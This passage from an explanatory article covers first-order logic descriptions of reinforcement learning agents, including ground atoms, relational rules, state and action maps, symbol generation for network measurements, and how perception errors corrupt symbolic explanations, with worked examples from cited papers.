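# First-order logic descriptions of reinforcement learning agents, for explaining and checking their decisions

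## What a first-order description of a learning agent contains

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent isn't told the right action. After acting, it receives a number, the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Most present-day agents store what they have learned in the weights of a neural network, which are the adjustable constants in a long calculation. First-order logic is a formal language for stating facts about objects and the relations between them. *Vejde* (2025), a paper on deep reinforcement learning over objects and relations, notes that researchers have long used this language to describe decision problems. A first-order description of an agent restates its situations and choices in this language so that a person can read them and a program can draw conclusions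 from them.

### An agent and its numbers

The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page describes a standard test environment, a grid of square cells with two rooms separated by a locked door. The agent and the key are in one room, and a green goal square is in the other. The agent must pick up the key, open the door and walk to the goal.

The *state* is the whole situation at one moment: where the agent stands, which way it faces, whether it holds the key, whether the door is locked. The *actions* that matter are turning left, turning right, stepping forward, picking up, and toggling, which is how the agent opens the door. The *reward* is zero until the agent reaches the goal. Success then pays 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so an agent that needs half its allowance earns 0.55. The *return* is the total reward an agent collects, and most researchers discount later rewards by a factor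 γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may specify a single action or a probability for each action. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, the discount factor, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Learning is a search for a policy with a high expected return.

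The network receives each tile as three numbers, not words, which stand for the kind of object, its colour and its condition. For a door, the third number is 0 if it is open, 1 if closed and 2 if locked. The agent's view covers 7 by 7 tiles, so the network receives 147 numbers, plus one for the agent's direction. The network trained on this task in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) has 12,038 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Even so, each weight is only a multiplier inside a sum, and one decision uses thousands of them, so a list of all the weights would not explain why the agent turned left.

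A good score does not reveal why an agent succeeds. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) recount in *GRAIL* that agents trained to play the video game Pong often rely on the opponent's position instead of the ball's. This works while the opponent's position is a good guide to the ball's, but it generalises badly when the game changes even slightly. In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Luo (2019) trained a network to take apart a column of four blocks, and it earned 0.940, the best possible return. When the top two blocks were swapped at the start, its average return was −0.940, a failure nobody could have predicted from the first score. Jiang and Luo object to opaque networks partly because people want to check whether a system is safe and complies with existing rules, and a list of weights gives them little to check.

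### The same scene in logic

First-order logic builds its statements from a few kinds of part.

| Part | What it is | In the key-and-door scene |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The name of one object | `agent`, `key`, `door`, `goal` |
| Variable | A placeholder for any object | `x`, `y` |
| Predicate | A symbol for a property or relation, true or false of given objects | `locked`, `facing` |
| Ground atom | A predicate whose arguments contain no variables | `locked(door)`, `facing(agent, door)` |
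| Connectives | ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) | `locked(door) ∧ ¬carrying(agent, key)` |
| Quantifiers | ∀ (for every), ∃ (for some) | `∃x carrying(agent, x)` |

A predicate's arity is the number of arguments it takes, so `locked` has arity one and `facing` has arity two. The description can use only a fixed set of predicates and object names, called its vocabulary.

A state then becomes a set of ground atoms. Bankosegger, Eiter and Oetsch (2026), in *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, do this for the scene itself. They replace the table of tile numbers with atoms that place each object at a pair of coordinates: in their example the agent faces east at (3, 1), the yellow key lies at (3, 5), the locked yellow door is at (5, 3) and the goal at (6, 6). An atom is true in a state if and only if it belongs to that state's set. Everything absent is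 false. The convention saves a great deal of writing, since nobody has to list all the cells where the key is not. It also means that an atom some procedure failed to compute looks exactly like an atom that is false. (How a program gets from numbers to atoms, and how it can go wrong, is a large subject.)

Suppose the agent has fetched the key and walked up to the door. In a small vocabulary the state might be:

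```
s = { facing(agent, door), carrying(agent, key),
      locked(door), opens(key, door) }
```

The truth of its parts determines whether a longer formula is true in s. ¬A is true when A is false. A ∧ B is true when both A and B are true, and A ∨ B when at least one is. A → B is false only when A is true and B is false. ∀x A is true when A is true for every object substituted for x, and ∃x A when A is true for at least one. So `∃x carrying(agent, x)` is true in s, because the agent is carrying the key. The formula `∀x locked(x)` is false, because the key, for example, is not locked. Expressing "every door is locked" requires restricting x to doors, so some systems, such as *Vejde*, give each object a type.

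Actions need symbols too. Shindo and colleagues split their vocabulary into state predicates, for what the agent can know, and action predicates, for what it can do. A rule, or clause, joins the two. One of their examples comes from a video game with ladders:

```
go_right(x) ← agent(x) ∧ ladder(y) ∧ left_of(x, y)
```

The left side of the rule is the action, and the right side lists the conditions. Each variable has an implicit "for every", so the rule covers any ladder in the game, including those that appear only on a later level.

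### One requirement, written twice

Suppose a building has three doors, each with its own key, and its owner wants the agent never to toggle a locked door unless it is carrying a key that opens the door. A propositional description has no variables or quantifiers, so it needs a separate line for each door.

```
toggle ∧ facing_door1 ∧ locked_door1 → carrying_key1
toggle ∧ facing_door2 ∧ locked_door2 → carrying_key2
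toggle ∧ facing_door3 ∧ locked_door3 → carrying_key3
```

Each name here is a single indivisible symbol. To a human eye `locked_door1` and `locked_door2` obviously share something, but the logic has no access to the resemblance, and a fourth door needs a fourth line. A relational description has predicates that relate objects, and one sentence is enough:

```
∀d ( toggle ∧ facing(agent, d) ∧ locked(d)
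       → ∃k ( opens(k, d) ∧ carrying(agent, k) ) )
```

The owner can write the first-order sentence "every door has a key that opens it" once and apply it to any building, including ones not yet built. For one particular building, propositional logic can express the same thing. Over a finite set of objects, "for every" is a long "and" and "for some" is a long "or", so a program can expand the sentence into a propositional list. If any key might fit any door, n doors and m keys give n lines with m alternatives each. That makes nine alternatives for three doors and three keys, and ten thousand for a hundred of each. Much of the computation that quantifiers require comes from this expansion.

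*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) lists two main purposes for first-order languages in this field: specifying a decision process compactly, and representing and learning policies that are not tied to a single instance. The basic step is *lifting*, which replaces constants with variables, so ON(a, b), "block a is on block b", becomes ON(X, Y). Two variables may stand for the same object, so `∃x ∃y (locked(x) ∧ locked(y))` is true even in a building with only one locked door. Ståhlberg and Geffner therefore add explicit conditions such as X ≠ Y when they lift a goal.

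Garrido-Merchán used the key-and-door scene to test whether the relational form helps in practice. He derived several imitators from networks trained on an 8×8 grid, then ran them unchanged on 6×6 and 16×16 grids. An ordered rule list, in which the first rule whose conditions hold decides the action, scored average returns of 0.947 and 0.988 on the new sizes. Decision trees that tested absolute coordinates, with splits such as "agent's column is at least 5", scored zero on both. The trees had a median of 359 or 387 leaves, depending on the method, compared with nine clauses for the rule list.

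This striking result is narrower than it looks. Decision trees built on the same agent-relative features as the rule list transferred about as well as the list did, so the benefit came from the choice of features, not the logic program. Most of the list's predicates, such as `facing_key`, are single symbols that take no objects as arguments, much like `locked_door1` above. The only predicate that relates objects returns the next move along a shortest path to the key, the door or the goal. The grid has only one key and one door, so the experiment doesn't test any statement about *every* door.

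### Descriptions that stop at ground atoms

The phrase "first-order logic" in a system's description is weak evidence that the system uses quantifiers. Two tools for explaining agents that manage mobile phone networks illustrate this.

*SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) introduces first-order logic with a quantified policy: for every user, if the user's data consumption exceeds the plan's limit, throttle the connection. The tool itself typically stores statements without quantifiers, such as `inc(users, Q4)`, which means that the number of users rose and is now in the top quarter of its range. The paper mentions that an operator could write a quantified constraint banning the scheduling of anyone in a given group, but the constraint in its experiment, `notSchedule(a_t, 6)`, applies only to user 6.

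*SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tool that follows the same pattern, for agents that also receive forecasts. The paper's background section uses a "for all" over moments in time, but the stored items are ground atoms such as `inc(tput, High, Dropping)`, which means that throughput has risen to a high level and is forecast to fall. Three directions of change, five levels and three trends allow at most 45 such atoms for each indicator, so replacing them with the numbers 1 to 45 would lose only readability.

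Stopping there is a defensible engineering choice. The small fixed stock limits the size of the tool's records, and Jabbari and colleagues report an explanation in about 0.65 milliseconds per decision, fast enough to run alongside a live network. But an operator who wants a statement about all users, or about some user, has to write it out for each user, and each new user needs new entries. Because the tool keeps a separate graph for each indicator, no single entry links, for example, throughput to packet loss.

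Systems that use variables often use only part of first-order logic. Jiang and Luo write their rules in Datalog, a restricted rule language, without negation. A block is on top of its column when no other block is on it, which their rules cannot express. They therefore cannot define `top(X)` from `on(X, Y)`, and instead give the agent `top` as a ready-made predicate.

### Whether the network or the rules decide

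The same rules can relate to an agent in two different ways, and much of the value of any result depends on which one applies.

In one arrangement, a neural network makes the decisions and a separate logical description is meant to explain them. Both phone-network tools work this way. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) also take this approach in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*. They observe a trained agent's actions and use inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples and background facts, to find rules that reproduce its choices. Because the description is separate from the network, it can be wrong about the agent. Garrido-Merchán's rule lists picked the same action as the network in about 91% of held-out states on the grid size used for training, and in the other 9% they explained an action the network did not take.

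The vocabulary also limits what the rules can describe. In the work of Veronese and colleagues, the user defines the predicates before the learning starts. If someone had described the Pong agent with predicates for only the ball and the agent's own paddle, the rules could not have mentioned the opponent, which the agent was actually following. They would have had to explain the agent's moves in terms of the ball, and they might still have fitted its play closely.

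In the other arrangement, the rule set is the policy. Jiang and Luo's agent has three parts: a state encoder that turns the state into atoms, a set of weighted clauses that deduces a value for each possible action, and an action decoder that turns those values into probabilities. For the task of stacking four blocks, the agent learned, in effect, to move a free block from the floor onto any column at least two blocks high. When a block moves for that reason, the rule itself is the cause of the move. Reading the rules also reveals gaps. Jiang and Luo point out that the rules do not cover the case where every block is on the floor, which is how the training task begins, so the agent moves at random until two blocks happen to be stacked. Some of the behaviour also depends on the encoder and decoder, which are ordinary code outside the logic. For example, when the clauses' values sum to less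 than one, the decoder shares the remainder equally among all actions.

Many systems fall between describing an agent's policy and being that policy. Shindo and colleagues' agent blends weighted rules with a neural policy, so the rules account for part of each decision. Duttagupta and colleagues' tool has an optional module that replaces the network's action with one that earned more reward in a similar past state. Garrido-Merchán's rule list is an executable program. It describes the agent while the network chooses the actions, but it becomes the policy if someone runs it in place of the network.

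### Explaining and checking

A logical description can be used to explain an agent's decisions or to check them. To *explain* is to answer a question about behaviour, such as why the agent toggled just now, by citing a rule and the atoms that made it apply. The answer may concern only one state. To *check* is to decide whether a requirement, stated in advance, holds in every state in question. If it doesn't, the check ideally also gives a state in which it fails. In a close relative of the key-and-door scene, Garrido-Merchán could list all 16,944 states the agent might ever reach, and a program can test a requirement on each of them. For most tasks of practical interest, nobody can write such a list.

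One of his eight-clause programs for the key-and-door scene shows how the two come apart. Two neighbouring clauses amount to this:

```
toggle ← facing(agent, door) ∧ carrying(agent, key)
toggle ← facing(agent, door)
```

The program checks its clauses from the top, so the lower clause can apply only when the agent faces the door without the key. A still earlier clause handles any state with an open path to the goal. If the agent toggles the door without the key, the explanation that it did so because it was facing the door is accurate and unremarkable. But the program fails the building owner's requirement, because the agent is toggling a locked door without holding the key. Toggling without the key changes nothing, so the same clause would apply at every later step until time ran out. These programs earn high returns, which suggests that they seldom reach that state on their own.

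This is a failure of the rule list. Only testing the network in that state can show whether it would also stay in place and toggle.

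## Turning measurements into true and false statements

The atoms in a first-order description are calculated from the agent's numerical inputs. In the key-and-door grid, the calculation is trivial because one of the numbers for the door's tile encodes whether the door is locked. In a mobile network, throughput is a measured quantity, so someone must choose the threshold above which it counts as "high". In a video game, the input may be only pixels, so a program must find the objects before it can determine how they are related.

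### The state map and the action map

A *state map* is a procedure that turns a numerical state into the set of atoms true in it. An *action map* turns each action into an atom that names it. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define both maps for agents in two grid worlds: the key-and-door scene, and an office where the agent collects coffee and mail. (The work on inductive logic programming by Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues is a separate paper.)

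Let S be the set of numerical states and A the set of actions. All the ground atoms that a vocabulary can form make up its *Herbrand base*, written here as B_S for the state vocabulary and B_A for the action vocabulary. The two maps are then:

```
state map:    F_S(s) = the set of atoms in B_S that are true in state s
action map:   F_A(a) = the atom in B_A that names action a
```

A rule-based program uses the maps to get from numbers to logic and back. It applies F_S to the current state, derives one or more action atoms from the rules, and looks up the real actions behind each atom. Those actions are the atom's *pre-image*:

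F_A⁻¹(α) = { a ∈ A : F_A(a) = α }

If an action atom had an empty pre-image, the agent could not carry out advice containing it. Veronese and colleagues therefore require the action map to be surjective, meaning that every action atom corresponds to at least one real action. Their rules for the office conclude `goto(coffee)`, but the agent can only move one cell left, right, up or down. To meet the requirement, they translate `goto` into single moves and add the state predicates that the translation needs.

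Several actions may still share one atom. Jabbari and colleagues apply their phone-network tool, SIA, to an agent that decides at each step which of seven users to serve, which gives 128 possible actions. SIA records only the percentage of resources that each group of users receives, so the record can stay the same if the agent serves a different member of the same group.

Conversely, one action can correspond to several atoms. The grid's pick-up action takes no argument and lifts whatever is in front of the agent. In a scene with two keys, it can correspond to either `pickup(key1)` or `pickup(key2)`, but a function of the action alone can return only one of them. A program also needs the state to choose the right atom.

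Veronese and colleagues assume that the user knows both maps in advance, but not that the state vocabulary covers everything relevant to the task. Gaps in the vocabulary are tolerable because the rules only influence how a network learns. When the agent explores, a recommended action gets weight 0.8 and every other action 0.2, so if one of five actions is recommended, its probability is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.5. The influence of the rules shrinks during training, and the network, which receives all the tile numbers, can learn to act against them. A description meant to explain or check a finished agent has no comparable way to make up for a missing predicate.

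### Three symbols from one measurement

SIA's symbol generator is a state map for measurements such as throughput, the amount of data delivered per second. It works on one measurement at a time, in three steps.

It starts with the direction of change. If u is the previous value, v the current one and θ a threshold, normally 5%, then the symbol is:

```
inc      if (v − u) / |u| > θ
dec      if (v − u) / |u| < −θ
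const    otherwise
```

Next, the generator ranks the current value among past values and assigns it to one of five bands, each 20 percentiles wide, from VeryLow to VeryHigh. Finally, it fits a straight line to the forecast values and ranks its slope among past slopes. A slope below the 40th percentile counts as Dropping, one between the 40th and the 60th as Fluctuating, and one above the 60th as Spiking.

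Jabbari and colleagues give an example in which throughput rises from 12.3 to 15.7 megabits per second (Mbps). The table shows this example recomputed from their inputs.

| Step | Inputs | Calculation | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 12.3, then 15.7 | 3.4 ÷ 12.3 = 27.6%, which exceeds 5% | `inc` |
| Category | 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles: 7.2, 10.5, 13.8, 18.2 | 60 + 20 × (15.7 − 13.8) ÷ (18.2 − 13.8) = 68.6 | `High` |
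| Trend | Forecast: 14.9, 13.2, 11.8, 9.7 | Slope of −1.70 Mbps per step, at the 23rd percentile of past slopes | `Dropping` |

The result is the atom `inc(tput, High, Dropping)`. In the slope calculation, the forecast steps run from 0 to 3, so the mean step is 1.5. The mean forecast is 12.4. The products of the step and forecast deviations from these means add up to −8.5, and the squared deviations of the steps add up to 5, so the slope is −8.5 ÷ 5 = −1.70.

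Jabbari and colleagues report slightly different figures, the 72nd percentile and a slope of −1.68. Interpolating between the listed percentiles gives about the 69th. The differences don't affect the atom, because every value between 13.8 and 18.2 Mbps is High. The categories hide small errors, including those in the forecast, but they also hide small differences that matter.

The English words are less precise than their definitions. "Dropping" means that the slope is among the lowest 40% seen so far, so a gentle rise would count as Dropping if most past forecasts pointed steeply upwards. "Constant" describes only one step, so a measurement that grows by 4% at each of ten steps gets `const` every time, although it has risen by 48% in total. Because the generator divides by the previous value, a rise from 100 to 105.2 is an increase of 5.2% and counts as `inc`, while the fall back to 100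 is a decrease of 4.9% and counts as `const`. When the previous value is zero, the formula has no result, so a programmer has to add a special case.

Actions go through a similar process. A cut in video bitrate from 1,200 to 750 kilobits per second becomes `dec(bitrate, 1200.0, 750.0)`, which keeps the actual numbers.

### Percentiles without stored data

A program could find the 60th percentile exactly by storing and sorting every past reading, but a network controller that runs for months can't do this for each of its measurements. SIA and the earlier tool by Duttagupta and colleagues, which sorts values into quarters, both use the P² algorithm instead. Jain and Chlamtac (1985), in *The P² Algorithm for Dynamic Calculation of Quantiles and Histograms*, designed it to estimate a quantile from five stored points. The p-quantile is the value below which a share p of the data lies, so the median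 is the 0.5-quantile.

The five points, or markers, stand for the minimum, the p/2-quantile, the p-quantile, the (1 + p)/2-quantile and the maximum. Each has a height, which is its estimated value, and a position, which is the estimated number of readings at or below that value. After n readings the ideal positions are:

1,  (n − 1)p/2 + 1,  (n − 1)p + 1,  (n − 1)(1 + p)/2 + 1,  n

When a reading arrives, every marker above it moves up one position. If one of the three middle markers is then at least one position away from its ideal position, the algorithm moves it one position closer, provided there is room between its neighbours. The algorithm takes the marker's new height from a parabola through that marker and its two neighbours, or from a straight line if the parabola would put the heights out of order. The third marker's height is the estimate.

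Jain and Chlamtac work through an example of estimating a median. Their first five readings, sorted, are 0.02, 0.15, 0.74, 0.83 and 3.39, and these become the markers' first heights. The sixth reading, 22.37, becomes the new maximum. The seventh, 10.15, falls between the fourth and fifth markers. The fourth marker is at position 4 and should be at 5.5, so it moves to 5, and the parabola raises its height from 0.83 to 4.47. After twenty readings the estimated median is 4.44. The true median of those readings is 2.43, while that of the distribution they came from is 6.93, so with this few readings even exact sorting gives a poor estimate. In larger simulated samples the algorithm was about as accurate as sorting, and the errors of both tended to zero.

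Jain and Chlamtac advise against the algorithm when the distribution jumps near the quantile in question. They note that counting each value may work better when a measurement can take only a few values. A packet-loss rate that is almost always exactly zero has both properties.

### Scenes in which a program must find the objects

SIA always receives the throughput in the same input slot, so that value needs no identifying step. An agent that receives images needs several more steps to form an atom, and each can go wrong.

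*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) describes a complete system for Atari games, from image to action. A neural network draws a box around each object, a clustering method assigns the object to a class such as "player" or "ball", and a tracker matches objects between frames so that the program can calculate speeds. A relation extractor then computes quantities such as distances, and rules choose the action. The relation extractor has a fixed number of slots for each class, and if the neural network misses an object, zeros fill its slot.

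In the game Skiing, the detector and classifier got only about four out of five objects right and labelled many trees as the player. In Boxing, the best rule set learned from true object positions scored 91.2 on average, compared with 51.8 for the best one learned from detected objects. The difference was much smaller in Pong, where the scores were 15.0 and 14.4. Grandien and colleagues attribute the lower scores to errors that accumulate from one stage to the next.

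Relations between objects are harder to detect than the objects themselves. Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, trained a network to detect relations such as `On` and `LeftOf` in 10,047 computer-generated tabletop scenes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of reported atoms that are true with the share of true atoms that are reported, was 0.68 overall and only 0.52 for `On`. A network would score 0.52 if, for example, it missed 48% of the true `On` atoms and 48% of the `On` atoms it reported were false.

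The network gives each atom a confidence between 0 and 1, so which atoms count as true depends heavily on the threshold chosen afterwards. Wu and Yu chose 0.5 for `On` and 0.3 for the other main relations. With a single fixed threshold, the overall F1 score was 0.28.

Many studies avoid the problem by taking the objects as given. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) gave their agents true object positions, but also tested what happens when 10% of detections fail and the rest are noisy. In the submarine game Seaquest, every method lost a significant part of its score when the noise appeared only after training, but their own agents lost little when they had also trained with it. In the game Kangaroo, scores rose under noise, possibly because it made the agents explore more. The simulation replaced each failed detection with the object's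 previous position, so it covered missing and imprecise objects but not misidentified ones, such as a tree mistaken for the player.

### How the map goes wrong

In SIA, a bad atom normally harms only the explanation, because the agent itself acts on the raw numbers. In the agents of Emunds and colleagues, symbolic rules choose which skill to use, such as fighting or surfacing, so a bad atom can send the submarine the wrong way.

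The predicates that Veronese and colleagues list for the key-and-door grid cover which objects exist, their colours, whether the door is locked and what the agent is carrying, but not the direction or distance of the key. A state with the key directly ahead therefore produces the same atoms as a state with the key three cells to the left. The agent should pick up the key in the first state and turn in the second, but a rule over these atoms has to give the same result in both.

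This limits how well any set of rules can imitate a network. Suppose 100 equally common states share one set of atoms, and the network turns left in 55 of them and steps forward in 45. A rule that always picks one action can match the network in at most 55. For all states together, the highest possible rate of agreement is

Σ_D max_a P( F_S(s) = D and the network chooses a )

where D runs over the possible sets of atoms. Better rule learning cannot raise this ceiling, but a richer vocabulary can.

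A small difference near a threshold can change a measurement's category. With the percentiles from SIA's example, 13.79 Mbps is Medium and 13.81 is High, although the difference is probably noise, while 13.9 and 18.1 are both High. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of such changes is greatest for stable measurements, because their values lie close together and the five bands are therefore narrow. Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. In Seaquest, the submarine should surface when its oxygen is low. Emunds and colleagues define "low" as below 10, but a language model had proposed 20 in its draft of the rules. At an oxygen level of 15, `oxygen_low` is false under the first definition and true under the second, even though the rule that uses it is written the same way.

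The percentiles that separate SIA's categories move as readings arrive, so the same throughput can change category. Suppose SIA has processed 10,000 throughput readings, all below 20 Mbps, when an upgrade pushes every new reading above 20. The P² algorithm gives old and new readings equal weight. The exact 80th percentile therefore stays in the old range until there are 2,500 new readings, a fifth of the total, and until then every new reading is VeryHigh. The exact 20th percentile reaches the new range only after 40,000 new readings. A reading of 21 Mbps, near the bottom of the new range, is VeryHigh at first and eventually VeryLow.

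Even if the agent follows the same rule throughout, selecting the best video quality whenever throughput exceeds 20 Mbps, the early records link that choice to VeryHigh throughput and the late ones to VeryLow. Someone reading only the atoms would conclude that the agent had reversed its policy.

A detector can report a relation that doesn't hold. Suppose block `a` stands behind block `b` but, from the camera's angle, appears to rest on top of it. The detector outputs `on(a, b)`. A rule for picking up `b` requires its top to be clear, so the agent first tries to remove `a`, which isn't in the way. The rule is sensible and the program applied it correctly, but the detector's output was false.

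### Why later reasoning does not expose the error

Every step after the state map works on the atoms it returns. Suppose the map returns a set of atoms D that is wrong for the current state but correct for some other possible state. A program that receives only D cannot distinguish the two states, so it must respond as it would in the other one. Valid deduction guarantees true conclusions only from true premises, and a proof that starts from `on(a, b)` can be valid even when `a` is on the table.

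Background knowledge helps when the faulty set describes an impossible situation. Wu and Yu point out that `On` and `Clear` exclude each other, which a programmer can write as a constraint:

```
∀x ∀y ( on(x, y) → ¬clear(y) )
```

If the detector outputs both `on(a, b)` and `clear(b)`, the contradiction shows that at least one is false, but not which. If it wrongly outputs `on(a, b)` and omits `clear(b)`, the description is consistent and the error goes undetected. Constraints over time, such as "a key never changes colour", also detect an error only when it causes a contradiction. Neither kind of constraint helps when two different states have the same atoms, because every atom is true in both.

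Finding the remaining errors requires information beyond the atoms themselves. Wu and Yu's planner keeps a confidence value for each atom, and when confidence is low, the robot looks closer or pushes an obstacle aside. This raised the robot's success rate by between 4.7% and 10.0%, depending on the task, but it can't help when the detector reports high confidence in a wrong result.

Running the same detector again on the same thing does not help either. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining robot that must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. One cell contains pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks like gold, and the robot's detector gives it a 60% chance of being gold. If the program treats anything above 50% as true, it records that the robot has gold, and every later step relies on that record.

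Li and colleagues show that keeping the probability instead of rounding it also fails if the program takes the obvious approach of treating each dig as independent evidence. When the robot digs three times in a cell that contains only pyrite and the detector makes the same mistake each time, the calculated probability that the robot has found gold rises from 60% after the first dig to 1 − 0.4² = 84% after the second and 94% after the third.

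## Choosing the form of the predicates

A designer can write the same measurement as several different atoms. When throughput rises from 12.3 to 15.7 Mbps, the designer can record `high(tput)`, `inc(tput, High)` or `inc(tput, Medium, High)`. All three are true, but a reader can infer different things from each, and some forms allow far more possible atoms than others.

| Format | Example | What it can express | What it loses |
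|---|---|---|---|
| Level | `high(tput)` | Where a value stands | Whether and how it has changed |
| Change and level | `inc(users, Q4)` | The direction of change and the new level | The old level and the size of the change |
| Start and end category | `inc(PRB, C1, C4)` | A rough size for the change | Differences within a category |
| Property of one object | `lit(floor3)` | The same fact about any number of objects | Connections between objects |
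| Relation between objects | `on(a, b)` | Which object is connected to which | Compactness, since every pair needs its own atom |
| Computed result | `next_step(key, turn_left)` | The outcome of a search or calculation | How the program reached that outcome |

### Levels and changes

Duttagupta and colleagues use several of these formats for two agents that run parts of a mobile network. Their slicing agent divides a base station among three virtual networks, or "slices", one each for broadband, sensors and traffic that can't tolerate delay. It gives each slice a share of 50 resource blocks, the units of radio spectrum, and one of three scheduling methods. Their user-scheduling agent decides which of seven users to serve at each step. Its input includes a group label for each user, and users with the same label have similar radio channels.

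| Agent | What the atom describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing | An indicator in one slice, averaged over ten readings | `inc(tx_brate, Q4)` |
| Slicing | The resource blocks given to one slice | `inc(PRB, C1, C4)` |
| Slicing | The scheduling method in one slice | `toPF(sched)` |
| User scheduling | An indicator averaged over one group of users | `const(DTU, Q4)` |
| User scheduling | The share of one group that the agent serves | `sched(0, Q3, 75)` |

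The last atom means that the agent serves 75% of group 0, and that this is in the third quarter of its usual range. Averages keep the vocabulary small, but they hide differences between users. The atom can be the same whether one user in a group gets all the data or everyone gets an equal share.

Duttagupta and colleagues describe `inc(users, Q4)` as a significant increase in users, but they define Q4 by the number of users, not the size of the increase. If the top quarter begins at 80 users, a rise from 90 to 100 and a rise from 10 to 100 both produce `inc(users, Q4)`, so an operator couldn't use these atoms to find sudden surges.

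Adding the starting category separates the two cases but increases the number of possible atoms. With five categories, recording the change and level gives 3 × 5 = 15 possible atoms for one variable, while recording the change, start and end gives 3 × 5 × 5 = 75. At most 35 of the 75 can be true if `const` means no change at all, because an increase can't end in a lower category than it started in. Jabbari and colleagues can keep exact values, as in `dec(bitrate, 1200.0, 750.0)`, because their agent picks its bitrates from a fixed list.

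Readers can interpret a category only if they know its boundaries. Duttagupta and colleagues define ten categories of five resource blocks each, but their summary of the format lists only C1 to C5. They report that the version of the slicing agent tuned for broadband nearly always keeps its allocation at C4, which they call high. C4 means 30 to 40 of the 50 blocks if there are five equal categories, but only 15 to 20 if there are ten, which isn't high.

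Designers must also choose how many categories to use. Jabbari and colleagues found that fewer than three made the explanations too general, while with more than seven the tool took longer to gather enough examples of each atom. They recommend an odd number, so that there is a middle category, and use five.

### Objects and relations

Unlike the formats above, which describe a fixed list of variables, predicates about objects can cover a list of any length. *Bridging the Gap between Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Representation* (Saad, 2010) describes a lift in a building with n floors. The predicate `current(f)` is true of the floor where the lift stands, `opened` is true when its door is open, and a third predicate, written here as `lit(f)`, is true of each floor whose call light is on. The lift can go up to floor f if `current(g)` is true for some floor g < f. This condition covers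 every pair of floors in a building of any height, although each predicate that describes the state has at most one argument.

This works because the only connection between floors is their order, which never changes. If the lift also had to track passengers, its description would need to record who wants which floor, as in `wants(anna, 7)`. A designer restricted to properties would need a separate predicate for each destination, such as `wants_floor_7(anna)`, and would have to add another whenever the building gained a floor.

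Stacking blocks is a standard problem in which most facts are relations. Gretton and Thiébaux (2004), in *Exploiting First-Order Regression in Inductive Policy Selection*, reward an agent when every block is where it should be. With `on(x, y)` for the present arrangement and `target(x, y)` for the desired one, the condition is:

```
∀x ∀y ( target(x, y) → on(x, y) )
```

Their language has negation as well as quantifiers, so it can express "nothing is on top of x" as `¬∃z on(z, x)`. Jiang and Luo's rule language, which has no negation, needed a ready-made predicate for this.

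Even full first-order logic can't define every useful relation from `on`. For example, `above(x, y)` means that x is somewhere higher than y in the same column. In columns of at most three blocks, this means x is either on y or on something that is on y. Taller columns need longer formulas, and no single formula works for all heights. Gretton and Thiébaux name "above" as a typical support predicate, which people add by hand because the learner needs it and the basic relations don't supply it.

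### Actions, times and situations

The simplest way to represent an action is as a constant, such as `toggle`. If an agent can move in four directions, rules built from constants need a separate rule for each. Garrido-Merchán avoids this in a program for a key-and-door task by treating the move as a term with a variable:

```
move(d) ← direction_to(key, d)
```

The rule recommends moving in any direction d that leads to the key. If several directions qualify, the program takes the first in a fixed order.

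An action can also be a predicate, as in the `go_right(x)` of Shindo and colleagues. A term can look identical to a predicate, but a term names a thing, so it can be an argument of a predicate. Saad can therefore write `occ(up(3), 5)` for "the lift goes up to floor 3 at step 5". In first-order logic, a predicate can't be an argument of another predicate, so a designer who makes `up` a predicate has to give it an extra argument for the time.

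Ståhlberg and Geffner combine the two approaches. For every action available in a state, they create a new object and an atom that connects this object to the things the action affects. Moving block b onto block c might become `Move(m1, b, c)`, where m1 stands for the action itself. They do this because their policy is a neural network that calculates a list of numbers for each object. Once an action is an object, the network can calculate a value for it in the same way, however many actions are available. However, the extra objects make the description larger. If 50 blocks lie on a table and any of them can go on any other, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 moves, each of which adds an object.

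Atoms such as `locked(door)` describe one moment. To compare moments, a designer can add time as an argument. Saad writes `holds(f, t)` for "fact f is true at step t", `occ(a, t)` for "action a happens at step t" and `reward(r, a, t)` for the reward r that action a has earned by step t. This also requires a rule for facts that nobody has changed:

```
holds(f, t+1) ← holds(f, t) ∧ not holds(¬f, t+1)
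```

The rule keeps f true at the next step unless the program can derive that f has become false. With such atoms, a designer can write requirements about order, for example that the lift's door never stays open for three steps in a row. However, the designer must fix the episode length in advance, and the number of atoms is multiplied by the number of moments.

The time argument has to appear everywhere it matters. Jabbari and colleagues give this rule as an illustration of first-order logic:

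```
∀t ( highLatency(t) ∧ highPacketLoss(t) → switchPath(lowLatency) )
```

The formula is meant to express that the network should switch to a faster path whenever delay and packet loss are both high. But `switchPath` has no time argument `t`, so under a strict reading, a single moment when both are high makes `switchPath(lowLatency)` true without specifying when the switch happens. Writing `switchPath(lowLatency, t)` would solve this.

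Gretton and Thiébaux use situations instead of clock times. A situation is a history of actions. S₀ is the start, and `do(a, s)` is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. The atom `on(b, c, do(move(b, c), S₀))` means that b would be on c after the agent moved it there. Situations let us reason about courses of action that nobody has tried, which the numbered steps of a single recorded run don't allow.

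### Counting the possible atoms

The size of a vocabulary depends mostly on arity. If there are n objects and predicate p has arity k_p, each of its arguments can be any of the n objects. The number of possible ground atoms is therefore:

N = Σ_p n^(k_p)

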